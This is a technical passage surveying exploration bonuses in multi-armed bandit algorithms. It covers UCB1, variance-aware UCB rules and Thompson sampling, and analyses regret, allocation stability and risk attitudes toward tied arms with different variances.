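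Haupt and Narayanan ran Optimistic ε-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ and 100 runs per setting, always including an inferior arm that pays −1. With ρ = 2 it was neutral between $U[-0.25,0.25]$ and $U[-1,1]$, and also between $U[0.25,0.75]$ and $U[0,1]$. With ρ = 0.02 it favored a fixed 0 over $U[-1,1]$. (One caption in the 2026 draft has the safer arm winning in the first of these settings, but the text and the panel's own label both call the result neutral.)

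The bonus fails at ρ = 0.02 because almost any bad luck outweighs it. At round 1,000 it is only 0.09 standard errors for the $U[-1,1]$ arm. If that arm averages −0.2 over its first ten pulls, which is quite ordinary, the bonus alone will not make the algorithm pull it again before round $e^{1000}$.

Theorem 3 may not strictly need a large enough ρ, although Haupt and Narayanan take this simulation as evidence that it does. Kalvit and Zeevi note that balance should hold in the limit for any bonus that grows faster than the $\sqrt{\log\log t}$ swings of the sample means, as $0.02\sqrt{\log t}$ does. With payoffs of standard deviation 1, however, this bonus overtakes $\sqrt{2\log\log t}$ only around round $e^{54{,}500}$. In practice, neutrality depends on whether the bonus covers several standard errors within the horizon, and the two values that Haupt and Narayanan tried are too far apart to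 show where neutrality begins.

### More than two arms

The bonus also keeps three or more tied arms balanced, which square-root weighting does not. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that any number of tied arms end up with equal shares if the inferior arms are clearly worse and ρ exceeds a threshold that depends on how many arms are tied. They conjecture that any ρ above 1 is enough.

Khamaru and Zhang settle the case of UCB1's own coefficient, for any fixed number of arms and any pattern of gaps. They use $\log T$ in the bonus instead of $\log t$, so the horizon $T$ must be known. An arm that trails the best by $\Delta_a$ gets close to

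$$n_a=\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^*}}+\frac{\Delta_a}{\sqrt{2\log T}}\right)^{-2}$$

pulls, where $n^*$ is the number for a best arm and makes all the counts add up to $T$. Arms with no gap all get $n^*$. The variance of the payoffs does not appear in the formula at all, so a steady arm and a volatile one with the same expected payoff get the same number of pulls in the limit.

This is *stability*, the property that each arm's number of pulls settles close to a non-random number as the horizon grows. Khamaru and Zhang show that it holds even when the number of arms grows with the horizon, as long as that number grows more slowly than any power of $T$ and a fixed fraction of the arms are nearly tied for best.

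The formula also gives an estimate for the case where ε-greedy was slow to find a better variable arm. If one arm always pays 0 and the other's payoff is drawn from $U[-1,1.2]$, UCB1 should choose the variable arm in about 75% of the first 1,000 rounds.

### What the bonus costs

An inferior arm also gets a bonus, so the algorithm keeps returning to it until the bonus no longer covers the gap. With a leading arm whose own bonus is negligible, that happens when

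$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N}}=\Delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N=\frac{\rho^2\log T}{\Delta^2}.$$

If we ignore the leading arm's bonus, UCB1 pulls an arm that is worse by $\Delta$ about $2\log T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) gives the same figure for normal payoffs with variance 1. An arm that is worse by 0.1 therefore gets about 2,800 pulls in a million rounds, which loses about 280 in total reward. Khamaru and Zhang's formula, which includes the leading arm's bonus, gives 2,490 pulls for two arms.

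Reweighted ε-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=t^{-0.49}$ forces about 1,130 pulls of the worse arm over the same million rounds, fewer than the bonus causes. But its forced pulls grow roughly as $\sqrt T$, while the pulls caused by the bonus grow only as $\log T$. By ten million rounds, ε-greedy has forced about 3,600 pulls of the worse arm, compared with about 3,100 from the bonus.

A smaller ρ reduces regret substantially when the sample means are reliable. The table uses payoffs from $U[-1,1]$ to measure the protection against unlucky draws.

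| ρ | Bonus in standard errors at round one million | Pulls of an arm worse by 0.1, if sample means are accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12.9 | 5,500 |
| 1.41 (UCB1) | 9.1 | 2,800 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 55 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | fewer than 1 |

Kalvit and Zeevi find that, with two arms, UCB1's regret is largest when the gap is about $\sqrt{3.5\log T/T}$, where it reaches about $0.32\sqrt{T\log T}$. UCB1 detects a larger gap quickly, and it loses little per pull when the gap is very small. Over a million rounds, the worst gap is about 0.007, well below 0.1, and the loss is about 1,190. With ρ = 2, the worst-case loss rises to about 1,680.

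### When the bonus is too small for the noise

UCB1's bonus is sized for payoffs between 0 and 1, or for normally distributed payoffs with a standard deviation of about 1. The designer therefore has to know the scale of the noise beforehand, and getting it wrong can hurt performance badly.

Even with the right scale, a rare bad run can produce very large regret. Fan and Glynn study algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible. For many continuous payoff distributions, including the normal, the probability that the regret exceeds $x$ is roughly $1/x$, ignoring constants and other slowly varying factors. For payoffs of 0 or 1, this probability falls faster, but still as a power of $x$.

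The usual cause is bad luck with the best arm at the start, so the hot stove effect persists in the tail. A run of poor payoffs of order only $\log T$ can make an algorithm neglect the best arm for most of $T$ rounds, and the probability of such a run falls as a power of $T$. Overrating a poor arm for most of $T$ rounds would require good luck in a number of draws proportional to $T$, because the algorithm keeps collecting data on that arm.

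Now suppose that the bonus assumes a standard deviation of $\sigma$ but the true one is $\sigma_0$. Fan and Glynn show that, for two arms with normal payoffs, the probability that the worse arm gets more than $x$ pulls becomes roughly

$$x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

If the noise is twice as large as assumed, the exponent falls from 1 to 1/4. Ignoring constants, the chance that the worse arm gets more than 100,000 pulls rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 18. The expected number of pulls of that arm grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\log T$.

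In the more general formula for two arms, the exponent depends on the noise of the better arm, not the worse one. The algorithm is unlikely to abandon a better arm whose rewards are steady, but it can easily abandon one whose rewards vary widely. A bonus that is too small therefore brings back the bias against variable arms, including those that would earn more.

Correlated payoffs have a similar effect, even if the designer gets their variance right. The bonus is calculated as if payoffs were independent, but when they are correlated, low payoffs come in streaks, and ten payoffs contain less information than ten independent ones would. If each payoff carries over half of the previous one's deviation from the mean, the exponent is about 1/3.

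Fan and Glynn replace $\log t$ in the bonus with $(1+b)\log t$. The tail of the regret distribution then falls as $x^{-(1+b)}$, and the expected regret rises by a factor of $1+b$. They prove that any algorithm with so light a tail must have at least this increase in expected regret. Guarding against noise twice as large as assumed requires $1+b=4$, which doubles the bonus and raises the number of pulls of an arm 0.1 worse than the best from about 2,800 to about 11,000. Other rules scale each arm's bonus by the arm's observed variance.

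Later work extends the finding and looks for a better trade-off. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) covers a much broader range of payoff distributions. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in problems where each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. In these problems, logarithmic bonuses keep expected regret low, while larger bonuses control the tail but raise expected regret somewhat.

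*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) adds forced exploration for cases where the payoff scale is unknown. If the algorithm forces up to $g(T)$ pulls of each arm, the regret beyond that budget has a tail of at most about $e^{-c\,g(x)}$ for some constant $c$. A budget of $(\log T)^2$, or about 190 pulls per arm in a million rounds, would make this tail decay faster than any power of $x$. Random exploration in Optimistic ε-greedy might offer some of the same protection, but at $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ it gives only about seven pulls per arm over the same million rounds.

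Payoffs with very heavy tails, where a few extreme outcomes dominate the average, are even harder to handle, and Haupt and Narayanan's model excludes them. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) proves that an algorithm not given a bound on the payoffs' moments must trade off its guarantee for a particular problem against its guarantee for the worst one. If the heaviness of the tails is also unknown, no single guarantee of sublinear regret can cover all the possibilities.

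### Bonuses that shrink too fast

UCB1's worst-case regret is larger than the theoretical minimum by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. Several newer rules remove this factor and are called *minimax-optimal*. The best known is MOSS, which uses the bonus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{0,\;\log\!\big(T/(K N_a)\big)\}}{N_a}} .$$

The MOSS bonus is large for an arm with few pulls and falls to zero once the arm has received an equal share of the pulls, $T/K$. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) proves that MOSS and eight related rules are unstable when all arms are identical.

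Suppose two identical arms have payoffs with standard deviation 1, the horizon is a million rounds, and each arm has been pulled 125,000 times by round 250,000. UCB1's bonus is then about 5 standard errors, but MOSS's is only 1.2. If one arm's sample mean is slightly more than 1.2 standard errors too low, its MOSS index is below the arm's true expected payoff, and the index can't rise until the arm is pulled again. If the other arm's index also stays higher for the rest of the run, MOSS never pulls the first arm again, and the other arm ends up with at least three quarters of the pulls. Praharaj and Khamaru show that the probability of this does not vanish as the horizon grows.

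The simulations covered all nine rules on two arms with standard normal payoffs, using 5,000 runs of 10,000 pulls. In every case, the usual confidence intervals for an arm's expected payoff contained the true value much less often than they should have.

Because the arms are identical, each still gets half of the pulls on average, and the lopsidedness appears only within single runs. When one arm is fixed and the other variable, symmetry no longer guarantees an even split on average. Consider a simplified rule with bonus $\beta/\sqrt{N_a}$, where $\beta$ is constant, which Praharaj and Khamaru use to explain the instability. If the fixed arm pays 0, its index is always positive. If the algorithm keeps pulling the variable arm, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the arm's sample mean will eventually fall below $-\beta/\sqrt{N_a}$. Its index is then negative, and the rule never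 chooses it again. Without added exploration, this rule is perfectly risk-averse between the two arms, however large $\beta$ is.

MOSS has such a nearly constant bonus only late in a run, so its bias should be milder, but the theorem doesn't measure that bias. To guarantee stability, the bonus must grow faster than $\sqrt{2\log\log T}$ standard errors, as UCB1's does. Praharaj and Khamaru leave open whether any optimistic rule can be both stable and minimax-optimal.

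## A bonus that grows with an arm's variance

UCB1 gives the same bonus to all arms with the same number of pulls, however steady their payoffs are. For an arm whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bonus at round one million is about 53 standard errors. An arm's average almost never falls that far below its true mean, so most of the exploration this bonus causes is wasted. *Variance-aware* rules scale the bonus to each arm's standard deviation, estimated from its payoffs. This saves many pulls, but it also makes the algorithm favor the more variable of two tied arms.

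### Fewer pulls for steady arms

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proposed an early rule of this kind, UCB-Tuned, alongside UCB1. Its bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}\,\min\left\{\frac14,\;\hat\sigma_a^2+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_a}}\right\}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the payoffs observed from the arm. The 1/4 is the largest variance that payoffs between 0 and 1 can have, and the inner square root allows for error in the estimated variance. As Wolf (2025), in *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, notes, the rule beat ordinary UCB in the original experiments but came without a regret bound.

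Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári supplied the theory with a modified rule, UCB-V. *A Comparative Analysis on the Performance of Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* (2026) gives its bonus, for payoffs between 0 and 1, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_a^2\log t}{N_a}}+\frac{3\log t}{N_a}.$$

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) restates UCB-V's guarantee that an arm worse than the best by $\Delta_a$ adds at most a constant times $(\sigma_a^2/\Delta_a+1)\log T$ to the regret. The corresponding bound for UCB1 does not depend on variance, so UCB-V gains most over UCB1 when the inferior arms have low variance.

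The bonus needs its second term because a small sample can make a variable arm look steady. An arm that pays 1 with probability 5% and otherwise 0 has a 60% chance of paying nothing in its first ten pulls. Its estimated variance is then zero, so with only the first term it would have no bonus, and the algorithm might never try it again.

Scaling the bonus by the estimated variance also protects against a designer's wrong guess about the noise, but it does not prevent every case of very large regret. According to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), the tail of UCB-V's regret distribution has the same form as that of UCB1's.

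The most precise results concern a close relative of UCB-V. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB*, study a rule that picks the arm with the highest

$$\hat\mu_a+B_a,\qquad B_a=\max\left\{\hat\sigma_a\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{N_a}},\;\frac{c_T}{N_a}\right\},\qquad c_T=\rho\log T .$$

This rule takes the larger of the two terms instead of their sum, and it requires knowing the horizon $T$. Here ρ is inside the square root. The paper's simulations and the calculations below use ρ = 2, which matches UCB1's coefficient. For a million rounds, $c_T$ is 27.6. An arm with a standard deviation of 0.1 whose mean is 0.1 below the best arm's gets about 280 pulls under this rule, compared with about 2,800 under UCB1.

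### Tied arms no longer share equally

Pulling an arm lowers its bonus, so the two indices stay close together. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the final numbers of pulls, $\Delta$ the amount by which arm 1 is better, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ the bonuses computed with the true standard deviations. Fan and colleagues' balancing equation is

$$B_2(n_2)=\Delta+B_1(n_1),\qquad n_1+n_2=T .$$

Now let the gap $\Delta$ shrink to zero. If both arms have enough pulls for the standard-deviation term to be the larger one, the equation becomes

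$$\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{n_1}}=\sigma_2\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{n_2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{n_1}{n_2}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

The arms are pulled in proportion to their variances. With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, the ratio is 1 to 25, so the steadier arm gets just under 4% of the rounds, whereas UCB1 would give it half. This ratio holds only at horizons above roughly 57,000 rounds. At a horizon of 10,000, the term $c_T/n_1$ still determines the steadier arm's bonus, and that arm gets about 8% of the rounds.

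A fixed payoff is the extreme case. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5 and the other pays 0 or 1 on a coin flip. The fixed arm has no standard deviation, so its bonus is $c_T/n_1$. Since the coin flip gets nearly all the rounds, its bonus is about $\sigma\sqrt{c_T/T}$, with σ = 0.5. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_1\approx\frac{\sqrt{c_T\,T}}{\sigma},$$

which for a million rounds is about 10,500 pulls, or 1%. The skew builds up over the run. The fixed arm has about 28% of the pulls after 1,000 rounds and 10% after 10,000. Luck changes the final count only moderately, to about 8,800 if the coin flip's sample mean is one standard error too high and 12,900 if it is one too low.

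As the horizon grows, the fixed arm's share of the pulls goes to zero, whereas risk neutrality requires it to approach one half. The rule is therefore risk-seeking, as strongly as plain ε-greedy is risk-averse. The designers included a variance term in the index to save samples, not to express a preference for risk.

The result for an exact tie is derived here, because the 2026 paper assumes a positive gap. Earlier versions come closer to stating it. *On the Precise Asymptotics and Refined Regret of the Variance-Aware UCB Algorithm* (Han and Xu, 2024) reports that pulls split in proportion to the arms' variances as the gap goes to zero, and that a much steadier arm gets on the order of $\sqrt T$ pulls, up to logarithmic factors. A later draft by Fan and colleagues writes the gap as a multiple of $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ and allows the multiple to be zero, which gives the same two results. Han and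 Xu also simulated an exact tie, but both arms had a standard deviation of 1/4, so the skew could not appear.

If two arms pay only 0 or 1, as when the reward is a click, and have the same mean, they also have the same variance, so the skew cannot arise between them. It can arise when an algorithm maximizes revenue or ratings, because arms with the same mean can then differ in variance.

### When the steady arm is slightly better

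Preferring the higher-variance arm adds no regret when the arms are tied, but it can add a lot when the steady arm is slightly better. *A Comparative Analysis on the Performance of Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* credits UCB-V with "faster commitment to stable, yet still optimal, arms". That holds when the gap between the arms is large, but when it is small, the balancing equation implies slower commitment, as in the following estimates for a coin flip and a fixed payoff over a million rounds.

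| Better arm and gap | Regret of UCB1 | Regret of the variance-aware rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip, by 0.01 | 1,140 | 22 |
| Fixed payoff, by 0.01 | 1,140 | 690 |
| Coin flip, by 0.002 | 740 | 12 |
| Fixed payoff, by 0.002 | 740 | 1,920 |

The variance-aware rule does better than UCB1 in three of the four cases, and by a wide margin when the coin flip is the better arm. When the fixed payoff is better, it loses more than UCB1 does at gaps below about 0.006. In the last row, the better arm is played in only about 4% of the rounds.

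Han and Xu find the same asymmetry in their regret bound. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is of order

$$\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\max\{\sigma_1,\sigma_2\}}\sqrt T,$$

where $\sigma_1$ belongs to the better arm, so the bound falls as the better arm becomes more variable. Fan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Asymptotics and Refined Regret of Variance-Aware UCB*, add a matching lower bound. The gain from favoring a variable arm is real if that arm happens to be the better one.

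### A better arm with an unpredictable count

If the worse arm has nearly all the rounds, its bonus is about $\sigma_2\sqrt{c_T/T}$. A better arm with much lower variance gets a substantial share of the pulls if the gap in means is clearly larger than this bonus, and almost none if it is clearly smaller. When the gap is close to the bonus, the split depends on the worse arm's random rewards.

Fan and colleagues turn this into an exact criterion for stability. The worse arm's count is always stable. The better arm's count is unstable if and only if the following three quantities all stay bounded along some sequence of growing horizons:

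$$\sqrt{c_T}\,\left|1-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_2\sqrt{c_T/T}}\right|,\qquad c_T^{3/4}\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},\qquad \frac{c_T^{3/2}}{\sigma_2\sqrt T}.$$

In words, the gap must be within a few standard errors of the threshold, the better arm must be much steadier than the worse one, and the worse arm must not itself be too steady for the horizon. To combine these conditions, let

$$d_T=\max\left\{\left|1-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_2\sqrt{c_T/T}}\right|,\;\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\right)^{2/3},\;\left(\frac{\sqrt{c_T/T}}{\sigma_2}\right)^{1/2}\right\}.$$

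The better arm is stable exactly when $\sqrt{c_T}\,d_T$ grows without limit. Near the threshold, this quantity measures how far the indices move apart when the better arm's count changes by a fixed percentage, relative to the random error in the worse arm's sample mean. If the error is as large as the separation, the better arm's count does not settle near any single value.

As the gap approaches zero, $d_T$ stays near 1 or above, so nearly tied arms are stable. The 99 to 1 split therefore appears in almost every run and does not average out. Two arms with rewards of 0 or 1 are also always stable, because neither can have much lower variance than the other when their means are close.

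Fan and colleagues simulate the unstable case with 3,000 runs of a million rounds per algorithm. The worse arm pays 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. The better arm pays about 0.484 or 0.518, so its mean is only 0.001 higher, exactly at the threshold. The better arm's pull counts cluster tightly across runs under ordinary UCB but vary widely under the variance-aware rule. By the balancing equation, moving the worse arm's sample mean from one standard error too high to one too low would raise the better arm's share of pulls from about 10% to 48% under the variance-aware rule, but only from about 57% to 63% under ordinary UCB.

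### Regret against precision

Fewer pulls of the worse arm mean lower regret, but also less information about that arm. Fan and colleagues work out the exchange rate. For fixed payoff distributions and a growing horizon, the variance-aware rule's regret divided by that of ordinary UCB approaches

$$2\max\{\sigma_2^2,\Delta\}.$$

(The factor of 2 implies an ordinary bonus of $\sqrt{c_T/(2N_a)}$, somewhat smaller than UCB1's.) The ratio is one half if the worse arm is a coin flip and the gap is at most 1/4, and 0.02 if that arm's standard deviation is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01. The confidence interval for the difference between the two means becomes 1.4 times as long in the first case and 7 times as long in the second. The interval for the better arm's mean stays the same length, because that arm gets nearly all the pulls under either rule.

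Near the threshold, the comparison reverses. When the better arm's rewards vary much less than the worse arm's, the variance-aware rule has at least twice the regret of ordinary UCB, and about 3.6 times the regret if the worse arm is a coin flip. In the coin-flip example, its interval for the difference between the arms' means is 53% as long as ordinary UCB's, while its interval for the better arm's mean grows without limit relative to ordinary UCB's. In both settings, the ratio of the two rules' regrets, multiplied by the square of the ratio of their difference intervals' lengths, approaches 1.

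### Benchmarks

Wolf compared eight algorithms on two arms that each paid 0 or 1, with a million rounds and 100 runs per setting. The variance-aware rules had lower regret than UCB1 in every setting. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.9, average regret was 238 for UCB1, 110 for UCB-V and 31 for UCB-Tuned. With rates of 0.895 and 0.9, it was 1,127 for UCB1, 347 for UCB-V and 212 for UCB-Tuned. An algorithm that tried each arm a preset number of times and then committed to one did even better, but only when that number was well chosen, and a designer rarely knows the right number in advance.

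Wolf concludes that variance-aware rules help most when gaps are small and uncertainty is high. The experiment can hardly separate the effects of small gaps and high uncertainty, because its "low-variance" and "high-variance" settings differ by only about 4% in variance. It also provides no evidence about the skew, since arms that pay 0 or 1 and have nearly equal means have nearly equal variances.

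Izri, Groz and Maniu (2026), in *UCB-min*, tested bandit algorithms on arms with very different variances. They used movie ratings from MovieLens, game recommendations from Steam, and synthetic problems with 20 arms, each with two normally distributed payoffs that the algorithm combines into one. Their rule, UCB-min, gives each arm the smaller of UCB1's bonus and a variance-aware bonus. The table shows average regret over 50 runs. Its UCB-min results are for the version based on Fan and colleagues' bonus.

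| Rule | Standard deviations 0.1–0.3 | Standard deviations 2–4 | Half steady, half noisy | MovieLens | Steam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB1 | 1,006 | 1,064 | 1,373 | 234 | 1,381 |
| UCB-V | 777 | 3,248 | 3,729 | 908 | 1,086 |
| Fan and colleagues' rule | 95 | 2,323 | 851 | 406 | 613 |
| UCB-min | 93 | 958 | 799 | 233 | 612 |

The gain for steady arms is about tenfold. The losses for noisy arms are harder to interpret because every rule assumed payoffs between 0 and 1, and both the noisy synthetic payoffs and the MovieLens ratings go far beyond that range. In the noisy synthetic problem, UCB1's bonus therefore covers only about two standard errors, and UCB1 explores less than its guarantee requires. This often lowers average regret but makes UCB1 vulnerable to the rare runs with very high regret that Fan and Glynn describe. Fifty runs are too few to measure that risk.

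UCB-min does not remove the preference for variable arms when payoffs really are between 0 and 1. An arm's standard deviation then cannot exceed 0.5, so after the first few dozen pulls of an arm the variance-aware bonus is always the smaller of the two, and UCB-min divides the rounds between tied arms just as Fan and colleagues' rule does.

None of these benchmarks includes tied arms with different variances. For a designer who cares only about total payoff, the evidence favors variance-aware rules when the payoff range is known, since the skew lowers the payoff only when the gaps between arms are small. These rules are a poor fit for a designer who needs tied arms to be used equally. An untested compromise is to scale every arm's bonus by the largest standard deviation estimated for any arm. Arms pulled equally often would then get equal bonuses again, and regret would still fall when all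 the arms have low variance.

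## Thompson sampling with and without added optimism

Thompson's 1933 paper began the study of bandit problems and proposed *Thompson sampling*, one of the most popular ways to solve them. The algorithm keeps a posterior distribution for each arm, which describes how plausible each value of the arm's expected payoff is, given the data so far. In each round it draws one value at random from every posterior and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data has a wide posterior, so it sometimes produces a high draw even when its sample mean is low.

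For normal payoffs with variance 1, Thompson sampling draws a value for each arm $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_a$ and variance $1/N_a$. Suppose again that one arm always pays 0.5 and the other is a coin flip that has paid 1 only twice in ten pulls. If the constant arm has also had ten pulls, Thompson sampling picks the coin flip with probability 25%. That probability falls as the constant arm collects more pulls, but never below 17%. Plain ε-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ would pick the coin flip with probability 2.5% at round 20 and 0.05% at round 1,000. Thompson sampling therefore recovers from bad luck far sooner, but it still doesn't divide the rounds evenly between tied arms.

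### Why tied arms do not settle

Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, show the reason with two arms that have the same expected payoff $\mu$ and noise of variance 1. Let $W_a=\sqrt{N_a}(\hat\mu_a-\mu)$ be the error in arm $a$'s sample mean, measured in standard errors, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. After $t$ rounds, the probability of choosing arm 1 next is

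$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2}{\sqrt{1/N_1+1/N_2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_2}{t}}\,W_1-\sqrt{\frac{N_1}{t}}\,W_2\right).$$

The sample means become more accurate as data accumulate, but the posteriors narrow at the same rate, so the errors stay the same size relative to the spread of the random draws. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are typically around 1 in size after a million rounds, just as they are after a hundred. If both arms have been chosen equally often so far, $W_1=0.7$ and $W_2=-0.7$ give arm 1 an 84% chance of being chosen next. The noise in the sample means therefore continues to affect which arm is chosen, and the choices determine which sample mean gets new data.

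Kalvit and Zeevi study the version of Thompson sampling for payoffs of 0 or 1, which starts with a uniform prior over each arm's success rate and draws from a Beta($S+1$, $F+1$) distribution after $S$ successes and $F$ failures. They prove that if both arms always give 0, each arm's share of the pulls tends to one half, while if both always give 1, arm 1's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1.

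After $n_1$ pulls of arm 1 and $n_2$ of arm 2, the probability of choosing arm 1 next is

$$\frac{n_2+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if both always pay 0,}\qquad \frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if both always pay 1.}$$

After nine pulls of arm 1 and one of arm 2, Thompson sampling chooses arm 1 with probability 17% if both arms always pay 0, and 83% if both always pay 1. The prior has a mean of 0.5, so every observed 0 makes an arm look worse than an untried one, and every observed 1 makes it look better. When both arms pay 1, the arm that has been pulled more tends to stay ahead. This process is Pólya's urn, in which each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour.

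Kalvit and Zeevi call the lopsided outcome *incomplete learning*, because the algorithm never identifies the arms as equal. In their histograms for two identical arms, from 20,000 runs of 10,000 pulls, arm 1's share under Thompson sampling ranges from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. This spread also occurs when payoffs are random. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) simulated two fair coins over 5,000 pulls, and arm 1's count spread over nearly the whole range from 0 to 5,000. Kalvit and Zeevi also ran the normal version on a constant 0.5 against a coin flip, and the shares again varied from run to run instead of clustering around one value.

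### The distribution of the shares

Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, describes the normal version exactly, assuming that all arms have the same noise level and the algorithm knows it. An arm's number of pulls is stable if the arm is inferior or is the only best arm. With two or more tied best arms, their shares of the pulls converge to a random limit. The distribution of that limit depends only on the number of best arms, not on the inferior arms, the noise level or the shape of the noise.

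Let $u_a$ be the share of a best arm and $w_a$ its accumulated noise divided by the square root of the number of rounds. If $s$ is the logarithm of the number of rounds, Han's equations are

$$du_a=(p_a-u_a)\,ds,\qquad dw_a=-\tfrac12 w_a\,ds+\sqrt{p_a}\,dB_a ,$$

where $p_a$ is the current choice probability and $B_a$ is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The share moves towards the current choice probability. The old noise fades as rounds accumulate, and each pull adds fresh noise. The random limit has the *invariant distribution* of these equations, the one distribution that the process preserves over time.

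The equations also imply that a lopsided run does not stay lopsided in the same direction forever. Its share keeps wandering, though more and more slowly, whereas in Pólya's urn each run settles at its own random share. In a rough linear approximation, a run's share at round 10,000 has a correlation of about 0.5 with its share at round 100,000 and about 0.2 with its share at round one million.

### Equal on average or equal in each run

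In Han's model, every tied arm's share of pulls has the same distribution, so the tied arms get equal shares on average. Haupt and Narayanan's definition of risk neutrality requires only equal average shares, so Thompson sampling satisfies it in this model despite incomplete learning.

The kind of equality that matters depends on who is affected. Chen and Lu point out that on a content platform where the arms are creators, unstable shares mean volatile traffic, and creators may respond by leaving or putting in less effort. *Balanced Sampling in Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits* (Xu, 2026) accordingly measures fairness within the run, by how far the actual sampling frequencies are from equal shares among the best arms.

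Every algorithm faces a tradeoff between balance within a run and regret. Chen and Lu define *allocation variability* as the largest standard deviation of any arm's number of pulls. They prove that worst-case regret multiplied by worst-case allocation variability must be at least of order $T^{3/2}$ for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T$. If worst-case regret is of the lowest possible order, $\sqrt T$, allocation variability must be of order $T$, the largest possible order. Reducing allocation variability to order $T^{3/4}$ raises worst-case regret to at least order $T^{3/4}$. The result also answers the question that Praharaj and Khamaru left open, by showing that no algorithm can be both stable and minimax-optimal.

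Their argument starts from two identical arms, each of which gets half the pulls on average. To keep regret low, the algorithm must sharply cut the second arm's pulls if that arm is slightly worse. But it cannot distinguish a very small difference between the arms from no difference, so it must sometimes treat one as worse even when they are identical.

### Tied arms with different variances

Han's model gives all arms the same noise level, so it cannot be used to detect a preference for steady arms. In *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, Fan and Glynn (2021) derive similar equations for tied or nearly tied arms with different standard deviations $\sigma_a$, when the algorithm assumes the same variance $c^2$ for all arms. They show that many versions of Thompson sampling have the same limiting behaviour, but they give no formula for the shares.

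When the noise is small relative to $c$, a linear approximation to their equations, which does not appear in the paper, gives arm 1 an average share of about

$$\frac12-\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{3\pi c^2}.$$

The more variable arm therefore gets less than half of the pulls. For the coin flip against a constant, with $c=1$, its average share is about 47%, compared with 22% under ε-greedy at ε = 0.1. Thompson sampling would count as risk-averse here by Haupt and Narayanan's definition, though only mildly. The share also varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than its average gap of about 3 points from an even split.

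The tilt grows if payoffs are noisier than the algorithm assumes. When the noise is far above $c$, the random draws hardly differ from the sample means, and the algorithm is almost purely greedy.

Telling the algorithm each arm's true variance would not remove the tilt. Against a constant arm, it would then choose the coin flip with probability $\Phi(W)$, where $W$ is the current error in the coin flip's estimated mean, measured in standard errors. High and low values of $W$ are equally common from one pull to the next, but the low ones last longer, so the hot stove effect recurs in a weaker form. At a choice probability of 10%, the next pull takes ten rounds on average, while at 90% it takes just over one.

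### Wider draws or higher draws

*Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) widens the posteriors by multiplying the variance of every draw by a factor $\gamma$, so the draw for arm $a$ has variance $\gamma/N_a$. In the two-armed formula, this divides everything inside Φ by $\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma=10$, the lucky errors that gave arm 1 a choice probability of 84% now give it 62%. With three or more tied arms, the wider draws also help restore balance, because the arm with the fewest pulls has the widest distribution and so is more likely to produce the highest draw.

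Yan and Zhong also study a rule that leaves the variance alone and adds a bonus to each draw:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\beta\log T}{N_a}} .$$

At $\beta=1$ this is the same size as UCB1's bonus at the horizon. For two tied arms, it adds

$$\sqrt{2\beta\log T}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_2}{t}}-\sqrt{\frac{N_1}{t}}\right)$$

inside Φ. Suppose that the horizon is 10,000 rounds, arm 1 has 60% of the pulls so far and both sample means are accurate. Arm 1's choice probability is then 27% at $\beta=1$ and 2.5% at $\beta=10.4$. The bonus pushes the shares back towards one half, whereas a larger variance mainly weakens the noise that drives them apart.

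Yan and Zhong prove that under either rule the $m$ best arms each get a share that converges to $1/m$. This is convergence within runs, so nearly every long run is balanced. Their conditions are

$$\gamma\to\infty,\quad \frac{\gamma(\log T)^2}{T}\to0\qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta\to\infty,\quad \frac{\beta\log T}{T}\to0 .$$

Halder and colleagues earlier proved the result for variance inflation with at most two best arms, and only if $\gamma$ grows faster than $\log\log T$ but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log T}$. They needed the lower limit on growth because they bounded the largest errors that could occur in a run. Yan and Zhong bound the average effect of the errors, so any growth is enough.

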